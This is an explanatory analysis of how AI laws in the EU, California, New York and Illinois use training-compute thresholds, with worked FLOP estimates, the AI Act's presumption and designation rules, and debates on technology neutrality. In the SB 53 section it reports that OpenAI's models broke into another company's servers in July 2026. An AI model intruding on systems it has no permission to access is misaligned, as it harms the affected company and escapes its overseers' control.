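# Technology-neutral AI regulation: what to add to training-compute thresholds when general ability comes by other routes

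## Training compute as a legal test, and what technology-neutral law means

An AI law has to define which models it covers. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois do this, at least in part, by counting the arithmetic operations used to train a model. A company whose model passes a set number of operations takes on duties such as notifying an authority, publishing a safety framework or reporting incidents. Legislators use the count as an easily measured proxy for what a model can do and what harm might follow.

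A technology-neutral rule applies to a system because of what it does or the risks it poses, however it was made. A compute threshold is a poor fit for this idea because it measures one input to one way of making a capable model. This hardly matters as long as nearly every highly capable model comes from an enormous training run. It starts to matter when comparable ability comes by another route: a model that reasons for longer each time it runs, a small model that learned from a larger one, several specialist models joined into one system or, far more speculatively, software that reproduces a scanned brain without any training. Whether to keep, supplement or drop the threshold then depends on whether the rule covers what it is meant to cover and whether an authority can enforce it.

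### Counting the operations

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers that a computer stores in a kind of scientific notation. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to produce a model. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compare it to the distance a car has travelled, as opposed to the car's speed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, illustrate the scale with the Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI data centres. One A100 has a rated speed of 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. Reaching 10^25 operations in a week would take about 53,000 of these chips running constantly at their rated speed, which chips in real training runs never do.

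For most language models there is a shortcut that ignores the chips altogether:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters (the adjustable values that training sets) and D the number of training tokens (the word fragments the model learns from). The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The model first makes a forward pass to produce a prediction, which takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. A backward pass then works out how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations and brings the total to six.

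Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model makes a convenient example because Meta published both numbers. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, the company's 2024 paper, gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That agrees with Meta's own figure, which is nearly four times the EU's main threshold and a little over a third of the threshold in the three US states. Meta would have needed to train a model of the same size on about 41 trillion tokens to reach the states' threshold.

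The shortcut assumes a dense model, in which every parameter works on every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, and the usual practice is to count only those, as *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, does in its own estimates. Two models of equal total size can therefore have very different compute counts. A developer can also estimate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds of use, the chips' rated operations per second, and the share of that rate they achieve. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept either method and allow an error of 30%. One of their worked examples is an image generator that took 200,000 chip-hours on A100s. At half of an assumed peak of 300 trillion operations per second, this comes to about 10^23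 operations. Because 10^23 is also a legally significant threshold, a 30% error could determine which side of it that model falls on.

People disagree more about which operations to count. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the large initial run on broad data, because later tuning added little computation and a developer would have to measure again for every tuned version. In 2024 tuning usually added about 1%, and the most they knew of was 14%, apart from one small robotics model. The EU and California also count later stages, which looks wiser now than it did in 2024 because developers now put much more computation into them.

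### The thresholds in law

According to Pistillo and colleagues, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 was the first legal instrument with a compute threshold. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. By then the EU had adopted its AI Act. Article 51 of the Act sets a threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations and requires the Commission to amend it when technology makes this necessary (ai-act-law.eu). California's governor vetoed a state bill, SB 1047, in September 2024, but the state enacted a narrower one, SB 53, a year later. *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (National Law Review, 2026) sets out its terms.

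New York and Illinois then adopted California's compute threshold. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) describes New York's amended law, and *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (National Law Review) gives the Illinois timetable. Some bills would create a mandatory federal regime, but none has become law, according to *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* (Tam, 2026).

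| Instrument | Training operations | What crossing the line means | Legal status, autumn 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51(2) | more than 10^25 | Presumption of "high-impact capabilities", which brings duties for models with systemic risk | In force. Duties apply since August 2, 2025; fines possible since August 2, 2026 | European Commission |
| European Commission guidelines | more than 10^23, if the model generates language, or images or video from text | Indication that the model is a "general-purpose AI model" | Not binding, but the basis of the Commission's enforcement | European Commission |
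| California, SB 53 | more than 10^26 | The model is a "frontier model" | In force since January 1, 2026 | National Law Review |
| New York, RAISE Act | more than 10^26 | The model is a "frontier model" | Amended March 27, 2026; takes effect January 1, 2027 | Rijo; Tam |
| Illinois, SB 315 | more than 10^26 | The model is a "frontier model" | Signed July 6, 2026; takes effect January 1, 2027, with many duties from 2028 | National Law Review |
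| US Executive Order 14110 | more than 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Reports to the federal government | Revoked January 20, 2025 | Pistillo and colleagues; Heim and Koessler |

None of the surviving laws relies on a compute threshold alone. The Commission can designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP using the criteria in Annex XIII of the AI Act, and the three states apply their heaviest duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

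The states' compute threshold is ten times Europe's, and it covers far fewer models. Epoch AI, a research group, had counted 33 public models from 12 developers at or above Europe's threshold of 10^25 by June 2025, as Rijo reports. More than a year later, Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* still described the models above 10^26 as a handful.

The lowest threshold, 10^23 operations, covers models that are small by any current standard. In the estimates that accompany *UberWeb*, a Llama model with one billion parameters and 9 trillion training tokens comes to 5.4 × 10^22 operations, about half the threshold. Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B, with 1.7 billion parameters and 36 trillion training tokens, comes to 3.7 × 10^23, which is above it.

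### Why compute became the first filter

The argument that training compute can indicate risk starts from scaling laws, the empirical finding that a model's loss, meaning its error on the prediction task it trains on, falls along a fairly smooth curve as developers use more computation in training. Lower loss tends to go with better performance on useful tasks. People can do more damage by misusing a more capable model, and more people come to rely on it, so its failures matter more.

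Heim and Koessler acknowledge that none of the three links is tight, and call training compute "a very crude proxy for risk". Some abilities appear abruptly as loss declines. On some tasks, performance fell as models got larger, then rose again in still larger ones. The last link also depends on factors outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well hospitals, banks and governments can absorb an attack.

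They still favour training compute, for practical reasons. A company about to commit tens of thousands of chips knows roughly how many operations it will use before it begins, so security duties can apply during training, when a thief could already steal the model. A cloud provider can confirm how much computation a customer used without seeing the customer's data or design. A developer can adjust its model's benchmark score without changing much else, whereas cutting the computation, for a given training method, makes the model worse. More computation also costs more money. At the rather optimistic chip-rental price Heim and Koessler assume, 10^26 operations cost about $70 million and 10^25 about $7 million, so most universities and start-ups would fall below a threshold set at either level.

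Pistillo and colleagues list practically the same advantages, but this is weaker corroboration than it looks because Lennart Heim is an author of both papers.

Both papers recommend using compute only as a first filter, a narrower role than their critics sometimes suppose. A company whose model crosses the threshold should have to notify the authority, test the model and assess its risks, and the results should determine which safeguards the company must adopt. Heim and Koessler add a principle that is also useful for measures other than compute, which is that cruder measures should trigger duties that are cheaper to meet and easier to reverse. They also think that most AI law should not use compute at all. Discrimination in hiring depends on how an employer uses a model, copyright problems arise with models of any size, and tort and criminal law apply after the harm. Pistillo and colleagues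 argue against relying on compute alone because small biology or chemistry models may be dangerous, companies may be creative in accounting for the compute they used, and the industry has no agreed standard for measuring it.

Governor Newsom raised the political objection when he vetoed SB 1047, asking whether regulators should look at a system's actual risks regardless of what it took to build. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an opinion piece published in Transformer the following month, replied that this would mean running expensive tests for dangerous capabilities on every new model, including thousands that plainly have none, and that start-ups could not bear the cost. This shows that models need some filter before testing, but not that the filter must be training compute. The alternatives the piece considers, such as the number of users, work poorly mainly because nobody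 can measure them until after release.

All of this depends on training compute remaining a good guide to a model's ability. Heim and Koessler wrote that it would become a worse guide if another approach replaced deep learning, or if pre-training came to matter less to a model's final abilities. They expected any such change to be gradual. Months later, the Transformer piece conceded that OpenAI's o1, a model that improves its answers by reasoning at length before giving them, might mark a move away from training compute as the main source of ability. It suggested counting other kinds of computation as well, or covering any model "with similar capabilities" to those above the threshold. The piece calls this "a bit of a fudge". The second suggestion also, in effect, adds a technology-neutral clause to a technical one.

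### Four meanings of technology neutrality

Lawyers argued about technology neutrality long before modern AI, mostly over electronic signatures, telecommunications, copyright and surveillance. Bert-Jaap Koops showed in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?* (2006) that people use the phrase to mean several different demands on the law. Four of these demands are relevant to compute thresholds, and a rule can meet one but not another.

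Neutral aims are the least demanding form of technology neutrality. The legislature states the effect it wants to bring about or prevent without specifying the technology involved. A law can do this and still use a compute threshold. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk, for instance, refers to negative effects on public health, safety, security and fundamental rights, and the Act counts training operations only to identify the models concerned.

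A rule is neutrally worded if its text does not name a particular technique. Drafters can easily name one without meaning to. Article 51 of the AI Act counts "floating point operations", while the revoked executive order and California's law count "integer or floating-point operations". Chips can also do arithmetic on whole numbers, and if training ever switched to it, a literal reader could say that the European count was zero. Heim and Koessler advise writing simply "operations", but even that wording assumes that the model was trained.

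Equal treatment means that rival technologies with the same effects bear the same burdens. Chris Reed's *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality* (2007) distinguishes two forms of this idea. A technology-indifferent law applies in the same way whatever technology a person uses, as defamation law does to a false statement in print or online. An implementation-neutral law singles out one technology but does not favour any particular version of it. A compute threshold is roughly implementation-neutral because, within the class of trained models, it treats different chips and most model designs alike. It is not technology-indifferent, since two models of equal ability can fall on opposite sides of the line because one developer used a more efficient training method.

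Durability, finally, is the hope that a rule will keep working as technology changes, which is usually what politicians mean when they call a law future-proof. Koops tied durability to legal certainty by arguing that a law should be abstract enough to last and concrete enough that people can tell what it requires of them. Brad Greenberg, in *Rethinking Technology Neutrality* (2016), doubted that neutral drafting even makes laws last. His field was American copyright law, where broad statutory language left courts to work out, device by device, how it applied to machines its drafters had never imagined. It may therefore be hard to predict how a neutral law will apply to new technology, even if its wording stays in force for decades.

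### The case against neutrality

Greenberg's worry leads to the main practical objection to technology-neutral law, which is vagueness. The AI Act is an example. It defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. This definition is close to purely technology-neutral because it depends on what the model can do, but a company with a mid-sized model cannot easily tell from it whether the law applies. The European Commission, which applies the definition, acknowledged in its guidelines that it contains no specific criteria for a provider to check, and that a precise list of capabilities and tasks was not feasible. So, less than a year after the Act entered into force, the Commission adopted a technical criterion of 10^23 training operations, which it called "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities"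 but the most suitable approach for now.

The other objection is that technology-neutral laws let officials and judges, rather than elected representatives, decide how far the law extends to new technologies. Paul Ohm, in *The Argument Against Technology-Neutral Surveillance Laws* (2010), defended statutes that name particular technologies precisely because such statutes go out of date. When a wiretapping law written for telephones no longer fits how people communicate, the legislature has to look at the new facts and vote again on how much power the police should have. A neutral law can be applied to the new technology without that vote.

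Ohm's argument is strongest for surveillance law, where he made it. Automatically extending a surveillance law gives the state more power over individuals, while automatically extending an AI safety law gives mostly large companies more duties, which seems less alarming to do without a vote. His argument also depends on someone revisiting the law, and a numerical threshold can become outdated without anyone being forced to revisit it. Europe's record on this is mixed so far. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) listed a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026. Two months later, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update, with tens of models about to cross a line drawn in 2023, and that the Commission had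 not committed to one.

### Scope and enforceability

A rule is over-inclusive when it covers cases that do not raise the concern behind it, and under-inclusive when it misses cases that do. Lyria Bennett Moses's *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007) lists both among the standard problems that new technology creates for existing law, along with uncertainty about how old rules apply and rules that have lost their purpose.

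Any proxy wrongly includes some models and misses others. One of the Commission's examples is a model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech. It generates text and is well above the 10^23 threshold, so the compute count alone would wrongly include it, even though it does one narrow job. The guidelines exclude this model by exception, and they also include a model below the threshold if it "exceptionally" displays significant generality. The second exception matters more for models that gain general ability by unusual routes, but it is harder to apply because a provider below the threshold has little reason to check whether its model is general.

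Lowering the compute threshold covers more harmless models, while raising it misses more dangerous ones. How much of either error a law can tolerate depends on what it requires of the developers it covers. A low threshold is defensible if they only have to file a notification, since an unnecessary one is a small burden. It is much less defensible if they need an independent audit every year.

A rule must be enforceable as well as well scoped. Heim and Koessler observe that the metrics closest to actual risk are often the hardest to measure, so a more accurate rule tends to be harder to enforce. Enforceability depends on five tests, and compute does fairly well on all of them, though less well than its defenders sometimes imply.

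1. The developer can know in advance that it is covered. Companies plan large runs carefully, and the EU relies on this: a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will pass 10^25, which may well be before training ends.

2. An outsider can check. Cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour, and an authority could compare those records with what a developer reports. Pistillo and colleagues point out that a threshold achieves nothing if the regulator has no means of learning that someone has crossed it. A developer with its own data centre leaves no such invoices.

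3. Evasion is costly. With a fixed training method, a developer can only get under the line by accepting a weaker model. The protection is thinner against a developer that changes its method, or that trains several models below the line and combines what they produce.

4. The wording gives fair notice. This differs from the first test. A company may understand a rule about user numbers perfectly and still have no idea, before release, whether it will apply. With compute the number is clear and the edges are blurred: the Commission declined to list exhaustively which activities count towards the total, because they are too varied and change too fast.

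5. Administration is affordable, for the authority as well as for the companies. Multiplying three numbers costs almost nothing. Supervising everyone above the line is another matter, and a fixed line takes in more models each year. The analysts whom Mondaq cites expect about 30 models above 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

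## The EU AI Act: a compute presumption with other criteria behind it

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, proposed in April 2021, had no compute threshold and no separate rules for general-purpose models. It regulated AI by its use, so software that screened job applicants would face strict duties and a spam filter would not, whatever technique either used. This was close to a purely technology-neutral law, but it left a gap. Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, explains that one general-purpose model could underlie thousands of applications, and nobody could judge its risks from any single one. Member governments began discussing the gap in November 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared, and Parliament proposed a tiered regime for foundation models in June 2023. Uuk speaks for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit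 that had warned of the gap in 2021, so he has some stake in this account, though the dates are public record.

The compromise of December 2023 added a chapter on general-purpose models with two main levels of obligations. Every provider must document its model, inform the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with systemic risk must also run evaluations and adversarial tests, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The number of operations used in training mostly determines which providers are in the upper level.

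### Two definitions without a number

Besides the generality and range of tasks already described, Article 3(63) requires that a general-purpose AI model can go into a variety of downstream systems. The definition mentions training only as an example, "including where such an AI model is trained with a large amount of data", so a model that became general in some other way can still meet it. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the whole Act, has the current wording. It also shows that Article 3 defines an AI system but not an AI model as such, which leaves some room to argue over whether something unusual counts as a model.

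Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed what the most advanced general-purpose models can do. The definition mentions no technique, and it compares a model with its contemporaries rather than with a fixed level. The European Commission accepts in its guidelines that the bar will move as the leading models improve. A model that could help someone plan a serious cyberattack in 2026 may therefore be far behind the leaders by 2030, and would then no longer have high-impact capabilities in the Act's sense, even though its abilities had not changed.

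### The presumption

Article 51 provides two ways for a model to enter the upper level. Under point (a), a model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, evaluated with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". Under point (b), it qualifies if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact. The compute threshold, set in the next paragraph, applies only to point (a). A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have high-impact capabilities.

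In the Act's preamble, on the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, the negotiators called training compute "one of the relevant approximations" for capability, given the state of the art when the Act took effect. They wanted an initial threshold that would later be adjusted and supplemented with benchmarks. They also wrote that any threshold or benchmark should strongly predict generality, capabilities and risk, a more demanding standard than most defenders of compute thresholds claim to meet.

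A model below the 10^25 threshold is not presumed to lack high-impact capabilities. If a model trained with 10^24 operations matched the best in the world, it would satisfy point (a) as written, and Article 52 as written would oblige its provider to notify the Commission. Article 51(3) lets the Commission change the threshold or add benchmarks by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that does not reopen the Act. Until the Commission uses that power, its guidelines interpret the duty more narrowly, so that a provider must notify only if its model passes 10^25 operations or if it has heavily modified a model that already had high-impact capabilities. The technology-neutral test is therefore valid law, but there is no agreed method for applying it, and classification depends almost entirely on the compute count.

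### Arguing a model out

A provider whose model crosses 10^25 may argue, along with its notification, that the model exceptionally presents no systemic risk. The text on the European Commission's *Article 52* page puts the burden of proof on the provider. In its guidelines, the Commission asks for benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training is unfinished, and strongly advises providers to add details of the architecture, the data, the training techniques, the tools the model will use and the length of text it can handle. The arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption of systemic risk into question.

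This stage is largely technology-neutral, because the main evidence is about what the model can do. Compute still affects the outcome, since the Commission will consider how far the model exceeds the threshold. A provider whose model was trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP has an easier case than one whose model used 9 × 10^25 FLOP and got the same benchmark scores.

The procedure is cautious, in that the provider's duties continue while the Commission considers the arguments. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end on the day the provider hears of the decision, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. The Commission will not release a provider from the upper level on the ground that safeguards, such as filters, make a highly capable model harmless. This seems right, because the duties exist partly to make companies build and maintain such safeguards.

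### Bringing a model in

Designation deals with the opposite error: according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it covers models that may pose systemic risks without reaching the compute threshold. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a body of 60 independent experts it recruited to advise on classification and evaluation. The European Commission's *Article 90* page gives two grounds for an alert, neither of which mentions training: the panel suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level, or that it meets the conditions of Article 51. An alert must state the facts and the panel's reasons. Under the European Commission's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), it also needs a simple majority of the panel's members, or 31 votes if all 60 seats are full. The Commission may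 then demand information from the provider and evaluate the model itself.

For the designation decision, Annex XIII lists seven criteria that the Commission must take into account. Osborne Clarke gives them in full.

| Annex XIII | What the Commission considers | Depends on how the model was made? |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Number of parameters | Yes |
| (b) | Quality or size of the data set, for example in tokens | Yes |
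| (c) | Training operations, or the estimated cost, time or energy of training | Yes |
| (d) | Types of input and output, including special ones such as biological sequences, and the state of the art for each | No |
| (e) | Benchmarks and evaluations, including the number of tasks the model performs without further training, its ability to learn new ones, its autonomy and scalability, and the tools it can use | No |
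| (f) | Reach in the EU market, with a presumption of high impact at 10,000 registered business users | No |
| (g) | Number of registered end-users | No |

The annex does not weight the criteria or require a model to meet a particular number of them. A model might have nothing to report under the first three and still qualify on the other four. In principle, this could include a hand-written expert system or an emulated brain, if either counts as a general-purpose AI model. Criterion (e) covers autonomy and access to tools, which depend on how someone has set the model up, so the Commission can also consider abilities that appear only once the model is connected to other software.

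Reach is the most technology-neutral criterion, but its legal basis is the least certain. The threshold of ten thousand business customers is modest for a successful software product. Only the Court of Justice can settle whether the Commission could designate an unremarkable model simply because half the companies in Europe relied on it. Article 51 refers to capabilities "or an impact" equivalent to the high-impact class, and the preamble mentions significant impact due to reach as a separate ground. But Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities, which suggests that reach alone is not enough.

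Designation also takes effect later than the presumption. A provider above the 10^25 threshold has duties as soon as its model meets the condition, possibly before training ends, while a designated provider has them only from the day the Commission informs it of the decision. So the provider of a highly capable model built with little compute can put it on the market with no systemic-risk duties until the Commission has noticed the model, examined it and issued a decision. Once designated, the provider must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment, and must give new reasons.

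### How the Commission counts

The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 turn these provisions into something a company can calculate. Among the output types that go with the lower threshold of 10^23, the Commission gives most weight to language, which a model can use to communicate, store knowledge and reason. It treats code as a kind of text. The Commission derived the threshold from the Act's preamble, which suggests that models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data should count as general.

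A billion parameters and 10^23 operations do not match very well. Among the Commission's unnamed examples, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters comes to 7.5 × 10^22 operations, below the compute threshold, while one with 600 million parameters comes to 1.3 × 10^23, above it. The Commission proposed a lower threshold in its consultation, then raised it after concluding that several small models among its examples were academic research projects, unlike the commercial products the Act was meant to cover.

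The definition excludes narrow models by output type and by range of competence. A model trained only to play chess or predict the weather fails the output criterion, even if its training took 10^24 operations. A music generator that sings lyrics meets that criterion, because singing counts as speech, but it falls outside the definition if music is all it does competently. The same goes for models that only sharpen or repair images. The output criterion applies however a model is built, but it is based on the assumption that general models produce words or pictures. A model that controlled many kinds of robot but produced only movements would not meet it, however versatile the model was, and would have to be covered by the exception for models that unexpectedly display generality.

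For the 10^23 line, a provider counts the operations that directly contributed to updating the model's parameters. For the 10^25 line it counts cumulative compute, which is broader: as a general rule, everything that contributed to the model's capabilities. That includes later tuning, and it includes generating synthetic training data that the public cannot access, even the data the developer throws away. If a developer merges existing models or starts from existing weights, the computation that produced those weights counts as well. It may leave out:

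- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- testing and red-teaming, which do not improve the model
- exploratory research and failed experiments whose only product is what the staff learned
- training the parent model in distillation, where a smaller model learns from a stronger one's outputs
- training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers during tuning

All operations count equally whatever their numerical precision, so a developer cannot shrink its total by switching to coarser arithmetic.

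An invented example shows how much these rules can matter. Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10^24 operations on pre-training and 0.6 × 10^24 on tuning. It also uses a 400-billion-parameter model to write 2 trillion tokens of practice material and keeps the best tenth. Generating text takes only the forward pass, about two operations per parameter per token:

2 × (400 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP

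All 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP count, including the compute spent on the discarded nine-tenths, and this brings the total to 1.02 × 10^25, just over the threshold. If the developer published the material online, the guidelines as worded would apparently let it exclude that compute, and the total would fall to 8.6 × 10^24. The Commission has a practical reason for this exception, since public synthetic data may be indistinguishable from everything else on the internet, but the exception makes the legal result depend on whether the data was published, which doesn't affect the model's capability.

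A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. That test is technology-neutral, but the indicator is again compute, with the line set at one third of what the original model took to train. For Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, which took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the line is about 1.3 × 10^25, which is above the Act's main threshold of 10^25. If the modifier does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the line for a model with systemic risk is instead one third of the main threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24. A company can therefore face a much stricter test because it knows less about the original model.

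The European Commission concedes that few modifications currently reach the one-third threshold and calls the rule "primarily forward-looking". A modification that made a model much more dangerous but used little compute would fall below the threshold. The same work is also treated differently depending on who does it. When the original provider keeps developing its own model, everything after the start of the large pre-training run counts as part of that model and adds to its total training compute. An outside company can do the same tuning without taking on any of a provider's duties.

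### What the Joint Research Centre's studies propose

In October 2025 the Commission's Joint Research Centre published six external studies meant to inform this part of the Act. It presented them as a way of evaluating models by compute, generality, capability, behaviour, reach and risk (Joint Research Centre, 2025). Their subjects include how to categorise models, use safety benchmarks and account for changes in a model's behaviour (MLex, *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation*, 2025). The studies are advisory and do not bind the Commission.

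Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, keep the compute threshold and try to make it workable. They propose that providers notify the Commission when they commit resources to pre-training, and that the Commission explain how certain a provider must be that it will cross the threshold. The guidelines had already moved in this direction by telling providers to estimate total training compute before the large run starts. Erben and colleagues also propose a procedure for adjusting the threshold, with regular reviews and continuing assessment by regulators and expert groups. Lennart Heim is an author of this study too.

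A second study in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes a method for measuring high-impact capabilities, which the Act's neutral test lacks. Because models that do well on one general benchmark tend to do well on others, the study combines each model's results on many tests into a single score. It uses principal components analysis, a standard statistical technique, to find the weighting that best captures how the models differ. The proposed tests cover general knowledge, graduate-level science, hard mathematics and programming. The enforcement authority would choose a reference model, and any model that reached its score would have high-impact capabilities.

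This approach is technology-neutral because a score does not depend on how the model achieved it. Statistics cannot determine where to set the threshold, so the study leaves the choice of reference model to the authority, on legal, policy and risk grounds. Choosing a new reference model every year would follow the Act's relative definition, while keeping the same one would turn that definition into a fixed standard. Either way, the tests would need replacing once every leading model scores near the maximum, because they would no longer distinguish between those models.

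The study on reach develops the last two criteria in Annex XIII. According to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*, the study proposes the number of people who use a model as a key indicator and sets out how to measure and report it. A user count would catch a popular model however it was built. But the count would be available only after release, and it would miss a capable model with few users, even though one of them could still use it dangerously.

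### Whether the threshold has moved

The Act's compute threshold had not changed by the end of July 2026. The European Commission's *Article 51* page shows the Act as consolidated on 27 July 2026, with the figure still at 10^25 and no amendment marked, and the text of Article 52 is also unmarked. The Digital Omnibus, the first revision of the Act, took effect that day. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), its main provisions postpone the duties for high-risk AI systems, ban systems that generate intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material, and simplify paperwork for smaller companies. It also changed the definition of "safety component" in Article 3 and added two definitions of company size there. The threshold was already under criticism when legislators made these changes, but they left the number and the definitions around it unchanged.

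It is harder to establish whether the Commission has designated any model below 10^25. Such a decision should be on the public list of models with systemic risk that Article 52(6) requires the Commission to keep up to date, not in the consolidated Act or the guidelines. In July 2026, Uuk described the first year of the rules without mentioning a designation, which is weak evidence that there had been none.

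The number of models above the threshold is uncertain for the same reason. The last firm figure is Epoch AI's June 2025 count of 33. If the tens of models that Bertuzzi expected in April 2026 have since crossed the threshold, the total is well above fifty, although some may never have reached the European market.

### Legal certainty against an outdated number

The threshold was meant to cover very few companies. In December 2024 the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of a training run at 10^25 in the tens of millions of euros, several times Heim and Koessler's estimate, and noted that only a handful of companies were developing such models. The Code of Practice is a voluntary document that companies can follow to show compliance. The experts who drafted its safety chapter wrote, in a statement on a Future of Life Institute website, that they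 had assumed about 5 to 15 providers would be covered, because the Act ties systemic risk to the most advanced models. Epoch's count of 12 developers in mid-2025 was within that range. If many more companies crossed the threshold, they would face obligations designed for the leading laboratories.

Technology has changed since negotiators settled on 10^25, in ways that support both raising and lowering the threshold. Cheaper and faster chips bring more models over the line each year, including many that are no longer close to the best. Under the Act's relative definition, that is a reason to raise the threshold. Better algorithms let a developer match the abilities of an older 10^25 model with a smaller training run, which is a reason to lower it if the concern is what a model can do in absolute terms. Recital 111 lists both algorithmic improvements and hardware efficiency as grounds for adjustment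 but does not address this conflict. Raising the threshold would fit the Act's definition, but it would also release from automatic notification models that are more capable than the ones the negotiators had in mind in 2023.

Leaving the threshold unchanged provides legal certainty, which the Commission also gives as a purpose of its guidelines. A change during a training run could add or remove duties after a company had committed its money. As long as the Commission is unsure where the threshold should be, setting it somewhat too low is safer than setting it too high. A provider whose ordinary model crosses an outdated threshold can get the duties lifted by arguing its case, at some expense, whereas a dangerous model below the threshold is not covered until officials find it.

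That defence weakens as the number of models grows. Each additional provider above the threshold must either comply with duties meant for the leading providers or submit arguments that the Commission has to read. Article 51(3) also requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary, so the Commission has less discretion than its hesitation suggests. And a threshold that officials, experts and governments all expect to change is a weak basis for planning. Regular reviews of the kind Erben and colleagues propose would give companies more certainty, because they would know when the threshold might change.

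The stronger complaint concerns the part of this power that lets the Commission add benchmarks. The Commission could publish a way to measure high-impact capabilities without changing the 10^25 threshold, and publication alone would not disrupt anyone's existing plans. Without such a method, point (a) of Article 51 cannot be applied to models below the threshold.

### The two routes under the five tests

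The design works well for models above 10^25 FLOP. Training compute can be known in advance and is easy to calculate. Providers must also record the number of training operations, training time and energy use in their technical documentation, which the Commission can demand to see. Evasion is harder than under a rule that counted only pre-training, because the compute behind discarded synthetic data and merged weights also counts, though the exemptions for parent models and public synthetic data leave gaps. The counting rules are clear enough to give providers reasonable notice. The design's weakness is its scope, which will become a bigger problem if the threshold stays the same while frontier models advance.

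Below 10^25, the rules are harder to evade, because a provider cannot escape a judgement about what its model does by changing how it made the model. But the provider can do little to predict that judgement, which depends on how rival models perform at the time, on seven unweighted criteria, and on what the Commission regards as equivalent.

Outside checks also have gaps. Providers of freely licensed open-source models below the upper level do not have to keep the technical documentation that other providers keep, so the Commission has the least documentation on a group that may well include the capable, low-compute models that designation is meant to cover. It can, however, download and test these models without first asking the provider, which it cannot do with closed models.

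The main constraint on using the Act's other criteria is administrative capacity. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, has more than 125 staff and expects to pass 140, according to Uuk. They have to supervise every provider of general-purpose models, read the rebuttals and make a reasoned case for each designation. Their powers to demand information, evaluate models and impose fines began only on August 2, 2026. On the Commission's reading, a company with a highly capable model below the threshold has no duty to report it, so applying the technology-neutral criteria depends on those staff, or 31 members of the panel, noticing the model first.

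## California's SB 53: a fixed line and the models that fell below it

Under California's SB 53, a foundation model counts as a frontier model only if it was trained with more than 10^26 operations, however capable it is. State officials have no power to designate a model below that threshold as a frontier model, and only the Legislature can change the rule. Two events in the law's first year showed the limits of this rule. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into another company's servers, and a state official later told legislators that the law had not required a report of the incident. In December, a co-founder of Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year were below the threshold.

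### From AI model to large frontier developer

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) narrows its scope through nested definitions. An AI model is an engineered or machine-based system that can "infer from the input it receives how to generate outputs". A foundation model is an AI model "trained on a broad data set", "designed for generality of output" and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A frontier developer is anyone who trains, or starts to train, a frontier model. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

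SB 53's definition of an AI model is close to technology-neutral, since it depends on what the system does with its inputs. Its definition of a foundation model adds a training requirement, which would exclude a general system that nobody had trained before the compute threshold even applied. The same definition would exclude a weather model trained with 10^27 operations, because the model isn't general.

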